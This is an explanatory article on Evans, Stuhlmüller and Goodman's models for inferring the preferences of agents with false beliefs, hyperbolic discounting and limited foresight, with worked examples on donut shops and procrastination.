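# Inferring the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent and time-inconsistent agents

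## Preferences, choices and systematic human error

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists study it to forecast how people will respond to a new tax or price. AI researchers study it because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs to know something about what that person values. Most methods assume that people choose what they prefer, apart from occasional slips. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit doesn't fit this assumption. A model that relies on it could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about the person's values, because it would attribute to them a strong liking for smoking when they would report a habit they regret.

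Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used the smoker to argue for a different method. They built two kinds of human error, false beliefs and inconsistency over time, into the model and inferred the preferences and the errors together from the same choices.

### Utility, planning and noise

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much an agent (a person or a program) wants it. Lunch at a vegetarian café might get a 5, for example, and a donut a 3. Machine learning researchers usually call this a reward function.

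A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of a sequence of choices. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards, which can be negative. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives golf as an example. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. Difficult shots have less certain results, and every stroke has a reward of −1. The golfer always knows the state in an MDP, but in a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the golfer has only beliefs about it and updates them with new observations. For example, a golfer who hits the ball into fog has to guess where it landed until more of the course comes into view.

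Real golfers do not always play the best shot, so the models add noise. Under the softmax (or Boltzmann) rule, an agent picks each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of α times the action's expected utility. The noise parameter α runs from 0, where choice is random, to infinity, where the agent always takes the best option. An agent choosing between options worth 2 and 1 takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time if α is 1, and over 99 per cent of the time if α is 5. Large errors are rarer than small ones under this rule. At α = 1, the agent picks an option worse by 0.1 nearly half the time, and one worse by 3 about one time in twenty.

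Such a model predicts behaviour from preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

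Bayesian inverse planning handles the same task with explicit probabilities. The observer starts with a prior probability for each possible goal, works out how likely a noisy planner with that goal would be to act as the person did, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Baker and colleagues introduce it with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. They wrote a version of the model for each explanation. The version with a single fixed goal can account for the turn only by treating her as a very noisy planner. Much of the trouble with preference inference arises in this way, when behaviour that a model cannot otherwise explain is treated as noise or as preference.

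### Why systematic error misleads

Random error does little harm to an inference. Suppose a person values a smoke-free day one unit more than a day of smoking, and chooses each morning by the softmax rule with α = 1. They will smoke on about 27 per cent of days. An observer with a month of records will see mostly smoke-free days and will probably infer that the person prefers not to smoke. More months of records will make the observer more confident.

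The regretful smoker smokes on all thirty days. Suppose the observer, again with α = 1, starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the person values abstaining one unit more than smoking or one unit less. Each day of smoking multiplies the odds that the person prefers smoking by *e*, about 2.7, so after thirty days they are roughly ten trillion to one. Changing α does not fix this, because for any α above 0 a softmax agent picks the better of two options more than half the time. An observer who allows for no other kind of error therefore has to conclude that people prefer whatever they pick more often, and when that is wrong, more data only makes the observer more confident in the mistake.

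Distinguishing a smoker's preferences from their errors matters when circumstances change or when a system acts on what it has inferred, though not for simply predicting whether they will smoke tomorrow. A shopping assistant with the wrong utility function would keep supplying the smoker with cigarettes. In the slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman list helping people overcome their biases as one of the things a successful method could do.

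Economists have long tried to infer preferences, rather than just summarise behaviour, for a similar reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little past evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The claim that citizens would be better off depends on having their preferences right, so good predictions of car sales would not be enough to establish it.

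False beliefs also cause systematic error. Someone who wrongly thinks that the nearer branch of a shop is closed will walk past it every time, and an observer who assumes they know it is open will infer that they dislike it. People can also be ignorant of their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film viewer who tries various genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Ten years after the work by Evans and colleagues, the paper still calls the assumption of approximately optimal behaviour a big limitation of IRL.

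### Preferences that reverse with time

The smoker makes plans and later abandons them, which is called time inconsistency. The best-known formal account is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of an outcome at delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between $100 and $110 one day later, setting *k* = 1 and measuring delay in days.

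| When the $100 is due | Present value of the $100 | Present value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 55 |
| In 9 days | 10 | 10 |
| In 30 days | 3.23 | 3.44 |

A month ahead, the person prefers to wait for the $110. Nine days before the first payment the two options tie, and from then on the $100 looks better. When the day comes the person takes the $100, against the earlier plan, though their liking for money has not changed. Exponential discounting, the usual assumption in twentieth-century economics, cannot produce this reversal, because it shrinks value by the same proportion every day and so ranks two payments a day apart the same way however far off they are. Someone with *k* below 0.1 would wait for the $110 even when the $100 was available immediately, so an observer has to estimate *k* along with the utilities.

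A hyperbolic discounter's behaviour also depends on how it predicts its own future choices. Evans and colleagues adopt the distinction between Naive and Sophisticated agents from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999). A Naive agent wrongly expects its later selves to share its current preferences. Offered the choice a month ahead, it plans to wait for the $110, makes no arrangements to ensure that it waits, and takes the $100 on the day. A Sophisticated agent has the same utilities and discount curve, but it predicts its later choice correctly and plans around it, for instance by asking the payer to hold the money back until day 31. If it has no way to avoid a temptation, a Sophisticated agent may still give in, as a Naive one does.

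Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, mention a smoker trying to quit who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet. A person who simply liked smoking would have no reason to do that, so an observer can learn more about her preferences from this one act than from watching her smoke for a month. It is less clear how often people leave such evidence. Ericson and Laibson count it as an open question why pure commitment devices are so rare in markets, and why people will usually pay so little for them even in laboratory experiments.

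When a person's ranking reverses, someone has to decide which ranking to count as the real preference. Evans and colleagues count the undiscounted utilities, which favours the smoker's long-term preference. Ericson and Laibson use "present focus" instead of the common term "present bias", because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. They point out that some theories of temptation produce the same reversals in choice from preferences that stay consistent, and they leave open which standard of welfare to apply. The smoker's stated regret supports the long-term preference, but a record of cigarettes smoked would not be enough to settle the question.

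### Where the ideas came from

Ng and Russell introduced the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which assumes that the agent makes no errors. Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal (a reward of zero everywhere does so for any behaviour), so they chose the one that best separated the observed behaviour from the alternatives. Later researchers replaced strict optimality with softmax choice.

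Economists had earlier developed a similar approach called structural estimation, in which they try to infer the preferences and beliefs behind people's choices. Rust (1987) extended McFadden's 1973 model of single choices to sequences of choices. In these models, people always choose their best option. Their choices look random only because each option's value includes a shock that the person sees and the economist does not. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the economist's predictions take exactly the softmax form. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model is equivalent to a popular version of IRL in which the agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. The same rewards lead to the same behaviour in both models, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them. Researchers therefore disagree about whether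 the noise reflects hidden reasons, a taste for randomness or mistakes, but they agree on its mathematical form, which does not bias people towards particular options such as the donut or the cigarette.

Inverse planning came from cognitive science, where the rational planner served as a theory of how people interpret one another. Baker and colleagues showed volunteers animated figures moving through mazes and asked which goal each figure was heading for. In the first of three experiments, with 16 participants, the model matched the answers best when it allowed goals to change partway. Every version of the model assumed that the figure could see its whole surroundings and so had no false beliefs. Baker and colleagues sketched an extension to unknown beliefs but left it for later work.

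Evans worked on this research before moving to Oxford. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), whose co-authors included Evans and Goodman, used inverse planning to infer whether one agent is helping or obstructing another. *Learning Structured Preferences*, by Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, combined Bayesian inference with the utility functions that economists use for goods that depend on each other, such as a bicycle frame and its wheels. The models of ignorant and inconsistent agents appear in Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, written in MIT's department of linguistics and philosophy. Its second chapter covers false beliefs and time inconsistency and represents each imperfect planner as a short program.

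### The Oxford project and its grant

By 2016 Evans was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks and the long-term future, and was working with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman at Stanford. Their main paper acknowledges money from two American military funders, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, and from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technology. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, the Future of Life Institute recommended $227,212 for a project titled "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'".

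According to the project summary, existing algorithms assume that people plan optimally, but people plan worse routes than Google Maps because they cannot compare as many paths, and they also procrastinate and act on impulse. The researchers set out to develop algorithms that learn preferences despite these failings. They planned to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgments about their preferences. They also planned to investigate whether the approach could enable an AI system to learn the whole of human values.

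By September 2016 the project had produced two papers and most of an online textbook. Evans presented the main paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in February 2016, and a workshop paper covered further limits such as short-sighted planning. Both papers relied on invented scenarios, and the human judges in the main paper assessed a fictional character's preferences instead of their own.

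## A formal model of agents with false beliefs and inconsistent discounting

Evans and colleagues start with an agent that makes only random errors, then add discounting and false beliefs one at a time. Each version of the model has two interdependent functions, one that gives the expected utility of each action and one that turns expected utilities into choice probabilities.

### An agent with random errors only

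Let *s* be the current state and *a* an action. U(s, a) is the utility the agent gets at once from taking *a* in *s*, and T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. The choice function C(a; s) is the probability that the agent takes *a* in *s*. It follows the softmax rule:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get a probability, divide the right-hand side by the sum of the same expression over all the actions available in *s*. The expected utility, EU, counts what the action brings now and what follows from it:

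EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

E is an average over the next state *s*′, drawn from T(s, a), and the next action *a*′, drawn from the choice function C in state *s*′. So to value an action, the agent has to simulate its own next choice. That choice depends on the expected utility of the actions available then, which depends on the choice after it, and so on until the agent reaches a final state, such as a restaurant, or runs out of time.

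Evans and colleagues point out that expected utility therefore depends on what the agent assumes about how it will choose later. This first agent's assumption is correct, including about the noise in its choices. If α is low, the agent allows for its later mistakes when it values a risky path.

### Discounting and the simulated next choice

The discounting agent needs two more quantities. The constant *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay, as before. The delay *d* is the number of steps between the present and the action under consideration. Both functions now depend on *d*:

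C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The delay counts the steps the agent has imagined in its simulation, and it is always 0 when the agent really acts. When *k* is 0, the model reduces to the agent that makes only random errors.

The Naive and Sophisticated agents differ only in how they simulate their next action *a*′, which these equations leave open. The Naive agent simulates it with delay *d* + 1, so it assumes its later self will weigh outcomes as it does now. The Sophisticated agent simulates it with delay 0, the delay that will apply when the time comes, so it predicts the action using its later self's weights. Both agents still value the results from where they stand now, using *d* + 1 in the expected utility.

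To see the effect, suppose that *k* = 1, a donut is worth 5, a meal at a café is worth 10, walking costs nothing, and noise is negligible for now. The road forks at the start into a short road and a detour. The short road reaches the door of the donut shop after three steps and the café after five. The detour avoids the donut shop and reaches the café after six. The table gives the discounted value of each option along the short road.

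| Steps walked | Donut | Café by the short road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fork) | 5/4 = 1.25 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| 1 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 10/5 = 2 |
| 2 | 5/2 = 2.5 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| 3 (the donut shop's door) | 5 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

At the fork, the Naive agent simulates the choice it will face at the door. The door is three steps away, so it uses *d* = 3 and compares 5/4 for the donut with 10/6, or 1.67, for the café. It predicts that it will walk on to the café. The short road is worth 1.67 to it and the detour only 10/7, or 1.43, so it takes the short road. At the door, *d* = 0. The donut is now worth 5 and the café 3.33, so the agent goes in and gets a donut.

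The Sophisticated agent simulates the same choice with *d* = 0. It compares 5 with 3.33 and correctly predicts that it would buy the donut if it took the short road. From the fork, the donut is worth 1.25 and the detour is worth 1.43, so the agent takes the detour and eats at the café.

The outcome depends on how much better the café is. If the café were worth more than 15, it would beat the donut even at the door, and both agents would walk past the shop. If it were worth 8, the Sophisticated agent would still prefer the café to the donut at the fork (8/6 against 5/4). But it would predict that it could not get past the shop, and the detour would be worth only 8/7, so it would settle for the donut. It would then behave exactly like the Naive agent, but it would have expected to end up with the donut.

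The two types would rank their options identically under exponential discounting, which causes no reversals. Evans and colleagues state in their talk slides that any other form of discounting makes an agent inconsistent over time.

The model uses a hyperbola because it is simple and well studied, but other curves can replace it. One alternative from economics is the quasi-hyperbolic form, which Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). It multiplies all future utility by a single factor β, and by another factor δ for each step of delay. With β at 0.4 and δ just below 1, the agent in the example would prefer the café until it reached the door, where the donut's value of 5 would exceed the café's discounted value of about 4. Under the hyperbola, the two options are already equal in value one step earlier.

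Noise has a large effect on these results. The softmax rule acts on discounted values, which are small when rewards are far off, so the same α makes an agent more erratic about distant rewards than about near ones. The Sophisticated agent would take the detour only about 53 per cent of the time with α = 1, but about 86 per cent of the time with α = 10. The project's online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, which Evans and Stuhlmüller wrote with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, often sets α to 100 or 1,000 for agents meant to make almost no random errors.

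In their own restaurant scenarios, Evans and colleagues also split each restaurant's utility into an immediate part, received on arrival, and a delayed part, received one step later. This allows for food that tastes good and then causes regret. Suppose the donut brings 8 on arrival and −3 a step later. Its undiscounted total is still 5, but at the door the agent halves the regret and values the donut at 6.5. The agent would then walk past the donut only if the café were worth more than 19.5, instead of 15.

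### Adding beliefs

So far the agent has known the state of the world. To allow for ignorance, the model replaces the known state with a belief p(s), which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule whenever it makes an observation *o*:

p(s|o) ∝ p(s) · p(o|s)

The term p(o|s) is the probability of making that observation if the state is *s*. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that a noodle shop is open, then sees from down the street that its windows are dark. If the windows are dark 20 per cent of the time when the shop is open and 95 per cent of the time when it is closed, the two possibilities get weights of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the person's confidence that it is open drops to 65 per cent. Suppose also that noodles are worth 9 to them and a nearby donut is worth 5. Without discounting, the noodle shop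 still has the higher expected value, at 5.9 to 5, so they walk there, but it is closed.

The choice and expected utility functions now depend on the belief and the latest observation instead of the true state. Writing *p* for the belief before the observation and *p*′ for the updated belief p(s|o), the full equation is:

EU(p, o, a, d) = E[U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + EU(p′, o′, a′, d + 1)]

The average now covers the states the agent considers possible after its observation, as well as the next state, the next observation *o*′ and the next action *a*′. The Naive agent still simulates *a*′ with delay *d* + 1, and the Sophisticated agent still uses delay 0. Because the agent simulates what it will see as well as what it will do, it can value an action for the information it brings. For example, it can value walking to a corner to check whether a shop is open.

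In this model, the agent weighs every observation correctly, so its false beliefs come only from inaccurate initial beliefs or from evidence that happens to be misleading. It can start out nearly certain of something untrue, but it doesn't engage in wishful thinking or ignore unwelcome evidence.

Beliefs alone do not easily explain the smoker's behaviour, even though the model allows any starting belief. The textbook considers a smoker called Fred, who knows the health effects and has tried to quit several times. One explanation without discounting is that he comes to believe, just before each cigarette, that smoking is worthwhile, and stops believing it afterwards. A Bayesian agent changes its beliefs only in response to observations, however, and it is hard to say what Fred observes. He has cravings, but a craving changes what he wants and gives him no new evidence about the world. The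 model therefore needs something besides beliefs to make his behaviour vary with the nearness of a cigarette, and discounting does this.

### Inferring the whole agent at once

With these pieces in place, an agent is a list of five items:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

They are its initial belief, its utility function, its type, its discount constant and its noise parameter. The type Y records whether the agent discounts at all and, if it does, whether it is Naive or Sophisticated. Joint inference means applying Bayes' rule to the whole list. If the observer sees the actions *a*₀ to *a*ₜ, then:

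P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

The likelihood P(actions | θ) is the probability that an agent with those five properties would have acted as this one did. The observer computes it by running the model forwards and multiplying the choice probabilities of the agent's real actions. Delays only affect the agent's planning, so the probability of each real action is computed with *d* = 0.

In the donut case, suppose the observer knows the utilities and knows that *k* = 1 and α = 10, but not whether the agent is Naive or Sophisticated. The agent takes the short road and eats a donut. A Naive agent takes the short road with probability 0.91, and a Sophisticated one with probability 0.14. Once at the door, either is almost certain to go in. If the two types were equally likely beforehand, the agent is now about 86 per cent likely to be Naive. A real observer also does not know the café value,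 donut value, discount constant or noise, and has to compare every combination of them in the same way.

For the prior P(θ), Evans and colleagues use independent uniform distributions on bounded intervals. Every value of *k* within its range is equally likely in advance, and knowing *k* gives no information about α or about tastes. This prior is convenient, but it doesn't reflect how real people vary. In a large population, some values would probably be much more common than others, and steep discounting might go along with particular tastes. Doubling every utility while halving α leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so behaviour alone can't determine the scale of the utilities, and the bounds on the prior have to limit it.

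The posterior has no simple formula, so Evans and colleagues approximate it on a grid. They restrict each continuous quantity to a limited set of values. For every combination of values, they compute the probability of the observed actions and multiply it by the prior, then divide by the sum of these products over all combinations. This exact enumeration involves no random sampling, but its answer is exact only for the grid. In the donut case with *k* = 1, the Naive agent prefers the café at the fork and the donut at the door only if the café is worth between 7.5 and 15. A grid with only 5 and 20 as possible values for the café would miss this explanation.

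A finer grid takes much more computation. With three restaurants, ten possible utilities for each, ten values of *k*, ten of α, ten for the agent's confidence that one shop is open, and the three types, there are just over two million possible agents. Giving each restaurant a separate delayed utility, also with ten values, raises the number to about two billion.

The computer also has to solve a planning problem for each of these agents. A direct recursion branches at every step. In the textbook's example, an agent on a line of whole numbers can move left, move right or stay put, so ten moves allow 59,049 sequences of actions. But many of these sequences overlap. The agent can be back where it started after two moves by staying put twice or by going out and back on either side, and the best plan from there is the same in all three cases. Dynamic programming stores that plan and reuses it,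 so ten moves require solving only 100 combinations of position and time remaining. The amount of computation then grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the plan, instead of exponentially.

Modeling beliefs cancels much of this reduction in computation. If ten shops might each be open or closed, there are 1,024 possible states of the world, and the agent has to plan for every sequence of observations that could change its beliefs about them. According to the textbook, the time needed to solve even simple problems of this kind exactly grows at least exponentially with their size. Evans and colleagues' implementation was therefore suited to small street maps and short episodes.

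### Planners with limited foresight

The same difficulty suggests that people do not plan this way either. Choosing investments or a series of scientific experiments is a problem far too large to solve exactly, so people presumably take shortcuts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman added three such shortcuts in the 2015 workshop paper *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. According to Kumar's summary, the paper covers agents that plan by Monte Carlo simulation, as well as two kinds of "greedy" or "myopic" agent, and shows that one concise model can accommodate them all.

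A Monte Carlo planner samples a limited number of random futures for each action and averages the results, instead of computing the exact expected utility. Its estimates are right on average, but it can easily miss rare outcomes. If an action has a 10 per cent chance of a large reward, a planner that samples five futures will miss the reward 59 per cent of the time. Unlike softmax noise, these errors depend on the structure of the problem as well as on the size of the stakes.

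At each step, a Reward-myopic agent takes the action that would be best if the world ended after a fixed number of further steps, which the textbook calls C_g. The agent does well when good short-term choices add up to a good long-term result. It does badly at climbing a mountain, where each step is more tiring than the last until the summit. Like the Naive agent, it keeps revising its plans and has false beliefs about its later selves. The textbook notes that its planning is much easier to speed up.

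The resulting behaviour can be quite different, however. At the fork, a Reward-myopic agent with C_g = 4 and no discounting can foresee the donut, three steps away, but not the café, so it sets out for the donut. Two steps later it can foresee the café too, so it changes its plan, walks past the donut shop and eats at the café. The Naive hyperbolic discounter, by contrast, set out for the café and ended up with a donut. An observer who treated both agents as simply "short-sighted" would therefore predict one of them wrongly.

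An Update-myopic agent counts all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after C_m steps. In reality it goes on learning. The model represents this by changing how the agent simulates its future beliefs. If *b* is its current belief and *b*′ the belief it expects to hold after an action *a* and an observation *o*, then:

b′(s′) ∝ I(s′, a, o, d) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum runs over all the states *s* that the agent might now be in, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* moves it from *s* to *s*′. The factor I accounts for what the agent observes on arrival. While *d* is below C_m, I equals the probability of the observation in state *s*′, as Bayes' rule requires. From C_m onwards I equals 1, so the imagined later self keeps track of its own movements but learns nothing from what it observes. Here the delay *d* only determines when this imagined learning stops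 and does not discount anything.

The textbook gives the example of a search for a restaurant in a foreign city. One known restaurant has a quality of 3. Further off are two neighbouring restaurants, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can find out by looking through the windows, so an optimal planner walks over, looks and gets the 5, less a small cost for walking. An Update-myopic agent with a low C_m assumes that it will be unable to tell them apart when it arrives. It values the trip at the average, 2.5, and may settle for the known restaurant. (In the full example it may also investigate other unknown restaurants closer by.)

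This kind of short-sightedness does little harm in bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown odds. The agent can test any machine in a single step, so it never has to travel to learn. Some evidence suggests that people plan like this. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* (2013) compared several models with people's choices in a bandit task. The best match combined partly myopic planning with a learner that gradually forgets what it has seen.

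To include the myopic agents, the textbook extends the list of properties to:

θ = ⟨U, α, b₀, k, ν, C⟩

The initial belief is now b₀, and ν indicates whether a discounter is Naive or Sophisticated. The new parameter C is the cut-off, which ranges from 1 to infinity and stands for either C_g or C_m. Setting C to infinity recovers the agent with unlimited foresight, and setting *k* = 0 gives one that doesn't discount. For simplicity, the textbook infers only one kind of myopia at a time, though it describes including both as straightforward. The list omits the number of futures a Monte Carlo planner simulates.

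The textbook also specifies that the observer needs to see the states and the agent's observations as well as its actions. Given b₀ and the observations, the observer can reconstruct the agent's belief at every step and multiply the resulting choice probabilities together. This requirement is hard to meet outside a simulation. For example, a record of someone's walk through a city doesn't usually include which shop windows they looked at.

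### What the model leaves out

The agent in the extended model still has a perfect memory, although the bandit experiment that supports myopic planning also supports forgetting. In the textbook's example, someone who walks around a big city for the first time will forget where most of the restaurants were, and may take a roundabout route when they return a few days later. An observer using the model would have to attribute the detour to noise, a false initial belief or an attraction along the way.

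The model also omits framing effects. People often choose differently when the same outcome is described as a loss instead of a missed gain, but U depends only on the state and the action, so the wording can't affect it unless the modeller includes it in the state. The exact planners also calculate probabilities and expected utilities without mistakes, whereas people often make mistakes even in simple choices between gambles.

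The choice between Naive and Sophisticated is a simplification. Sarver also covers partial naivete, in which people know they will be tempted but underestimate how strongly, and the variables Y and ν have no value for this case. Someone who buys a small packet of biscuits instead of a large one, and then goes back for another, might be better described as partially naive than as either extreme.

Finally, the agent's utility function stays fixed, although its beliefs can change as it learns and its ranking of the options can change as they draw nearer. If a person ate donuts all spring and salads all summer because they had stopped liking donuts, the model could explain the change only as noise, new information or a difference in what was close at hand.

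## What the models infer from simulated choices

Evans and colleagues tried the model on a few invented episodes before they compared it with human judges. In each episode, an agent takes a short series of actions and an observer infers what it wants. According to their talk slides, the aim was to show that an observer who assumes optimality makes mistakes about preferences in "simple, uncontrived, everyday scenarios". The textbook adds a case about procrastination and one about trying new things.

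### A walk towards the café that ends at the donut shop

The restaurant episodes take place on a small street map. In the textbook's version, the direct road to a vegetarian café takes seven steps and passes Donut North, a donut shop five steps from the start. Donut South, a branch of the same chain, is four steps from the start in another direction. A nine-step route to the café avoids Donut North and passes a noodle shop.

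In one episode the agent walks up the direct road, turns off and eats at Donut North. Suppose it knows the area and likes both branches equally. If it made no errors and kept to its plan, it would have gone to Donut South, which is nearer, for a donut, or kept walking to reach the café. Under the model of Evans and colleagues, either the agent's choices are very noisy or it is a Naive discounter that set out for the café and gave in to temptation.

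If the agent is Naive, an observer can roughly estimate how much it values the café. In the earlier donut-and-café example, with *k* = 1, the café's discounted value had to be higher than the donut's at the fork (*c*/6 > 5/4) but lower at the door (*c*/3 < 5), so its undiscounted value *c* had to lie between 7.5 and 15.

This calculation assumes that the observer knows where the agent was heading. In the simpler example, someone who just wanted a donut would have walked the same way. On the map, Donut South removes this ambiguity, because a person who wanted a donut all along would have gone there. It also narrows the range of possible values for the café. With the same *k* and no walking costs, the café's discounted value must be higher than Donut South's at the start (*c*/8 against 5/5) and lower than Donut North's when the agent is one step from Donut North (*c*/4 against 5/2), so *c*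 is between 8 and 10.

The Naive explanation works only for a narrow range of café values, which makes it informative but also counts against it. If the observer began by thinking that the café could be worth anything from 0 to 20, only a tenth of those values would make a Naive agent behave like this. Bayes' rule averages the probability of the behavior over all of those values, so high noise remains a serious alternative explanation.

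An observer who assumes the agent is optimal can explain the walk only as noise in the agent's choices. The walk then reveals little about the agent's tastes, since someone who turns almost at random could end up anywhere. The observer also has no reason to expect the agent to repeat the walk, whereas a Naive agent in the same position would repeat it.

### The detour past the noodle shop

In another episode, the agent leaves the direct road before Donut North, takes the long route and eats at the café. If it knows the area, its choice could be explained by high noise or by Sophisticated planning to avoid temptation. The Sophisticated explanation links the value of the café to the discount constant, because the café must be worth the longer walk but not so much that the agent could pass Donut North without stopping.

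In the donut-and-café example, the two quantities depend on each other. The detour takes six steps, so to choose it the agent must prefer *c*/(1 + 6*k*) to 5/(1 + 3*k*) at the fork and also expect to give in at the door.

| Discount constant *k* | Café's value if a Naive agent gives in | Café's value if a Sophisticated agent takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 to 6 | No value fits |
| 0.5 | 7 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
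| 1 | 7.5 to 15 | 8.75 to 15 |
| 2 | 7.9 to 25 | 9.3 to 25 |
| 4 | 8.1 to 45 | 9.6 to 45 |

The lower limits barely change once *k* reaches 0.5, but the upper limits keep rising, because a steep discounter can give in even when the café is worth many times more than the donut. An observer who does not know *k* can therefore be fairly confident that the agent prefers the café, but cannot tell by how much. The detour also rules out mild discounting (*k* below 1/6), because an agent tempted enough to need the detour would then not think the extra step worthwhile.

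Evans and colleagues then drop the assumption that the agent knows the area. Suppose the noodle shop on the long route is closed and the agent may not know this. The agent might have gone that way for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. Here too, what the model infers about the agent's preferences depends on what the agent believed. The route is best explained by a strong liking for noodles if the agent firmly believed the shop was open, but it gives no information about that liking if the agent knew the shop was closed.

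The belief need not be strong. Take an agent without discounting that gets 2 more utility from the noodles than from the café and, as in the textbook, loses 0.1 for each step it walks. Suppose that on reaching the corner it can see whether the shop is open. If the shop is open, the agent gains 2.2 by going that way, 2 from the better food and 0.2 from walking two fewer steps than to the café. If the shop is closed, it loses 0.2 on the longer walk. The detour is worthwhile if the agent thinks the shop has more than a one-in-twelve chance of being open.

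If the agent was really avoiding donuts, an observer who allowed for false beliefs but not for discounting could therefore explain the walk, besides as noise, only by a liking for noodles that the agent might not have. An observer who allowed for both errors would be less certain, and should be, since a single walk is consistent with both explanations. Seeing a second walk on a day when the agent knew that the noodle shop was closed would help a good deal.

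### Two donuts and one salad

The last restaurant case combines two episodes in which the agent eats at the donut store with one in which it takes the detour to the café. Evans and colleagues report that their model gives a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that the agent prefers the café in terms of undiscounted utility. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and attributes the detour to noise.

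The disagreement arises because someone who prefers donuts would make the two donut visits, but so would someone who prefers the café and gives in when a donut is close. Only the second person has a reason to take the detour. The detour is therefore stronger evidence of preference than either donut visit, much as flushing cigarettes down the toilet can be stronger evidence than a month of smoking.

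Still, a probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, with odds of about 1.4 to 1. High noise could explain all three episodes, and if the agent is noisy, the two donut visits count in favour of donuts. Evans and colleagues found that the probability rises above 0.59 when they give high noise a lower prior probability. The exact figure therefore depends on an assumption about noise that cannot be tested with these three episodes. The case still shows that a reasonable observer can reject the rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often.

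The noise explanation also leads to poor forecasts. An observer who decides that the agent is erratic enough to take a long detour for no reason can predict little about its next choice. Evans and colleagues note that the model without time inconsistency makes highly uncertain predictions for this reason.

### Work left until the last day

In the textbook's procrastination case, an agent has a tedious task and a deadline ten days away. Each day it can work or wait. Working has an immediate utility of −1 and brings a reward *R* the next day, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. The tenth day is only for collecting the reward, so the agent can work on any of the first nine days. It waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

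The textbook compares two models that receive one day's choice at a time. The Optimal model assumes an agent that is consistent over time apart from softmax noise. The Possibly Discounting model also allows Naive discounters, with *k* set to 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Both start with eight equally likely values for *R* (0.5 and the whole numbers from 2 to 8) and allow noise levels from almost zero to high enough that choices are almost random.

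A consistent agent with little noise would do the task on the first day if the reward exceeded the cost, and otherwise never. After the agent has waited for eight days, the Optimal model therefore infers that *R* is almost certainly below 1, and it gives a probability of only 0.005 that the agent will do the work with two days left. Choosing almost at random could also explain the waiting, but the probability of such an agent waiting eight times in a row is only about 1 in 256.

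A Naive discounter can put off a task it cares about. Suppose *R* is 7 and *k* is 4. On the first day, working now is worth −1 + 7/5, or 0.4, and working tomorrow is worth −1/5 + 6.9/9, or about 0.57, so the agent plans to work tomorrow. The next day it makes nearly the same comparison and puts the task off again. By its last chance, the reward has fallen to 6.2, so working is worth −1 + 6.2/5, or 0.24. The agent does the work because it can no longer postpone it and 0.24 is more than the 0 it would get for not working.

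The Possibly Discounting model puts the probability of last-minute work at about 0.2. The textbook explains that it is no higher because the agent might be consistent and uninterested in the reward, or might discount so steeply that it never does the work. Of the 40 combinations of *R* and *k*, 16 produce an agent that, with little noise, waits through the first eight days. Four of these agents then do the work and twelve miss the deadline, which would give a probability of 0.25. Including noisier agents lowers it to about 0.2.

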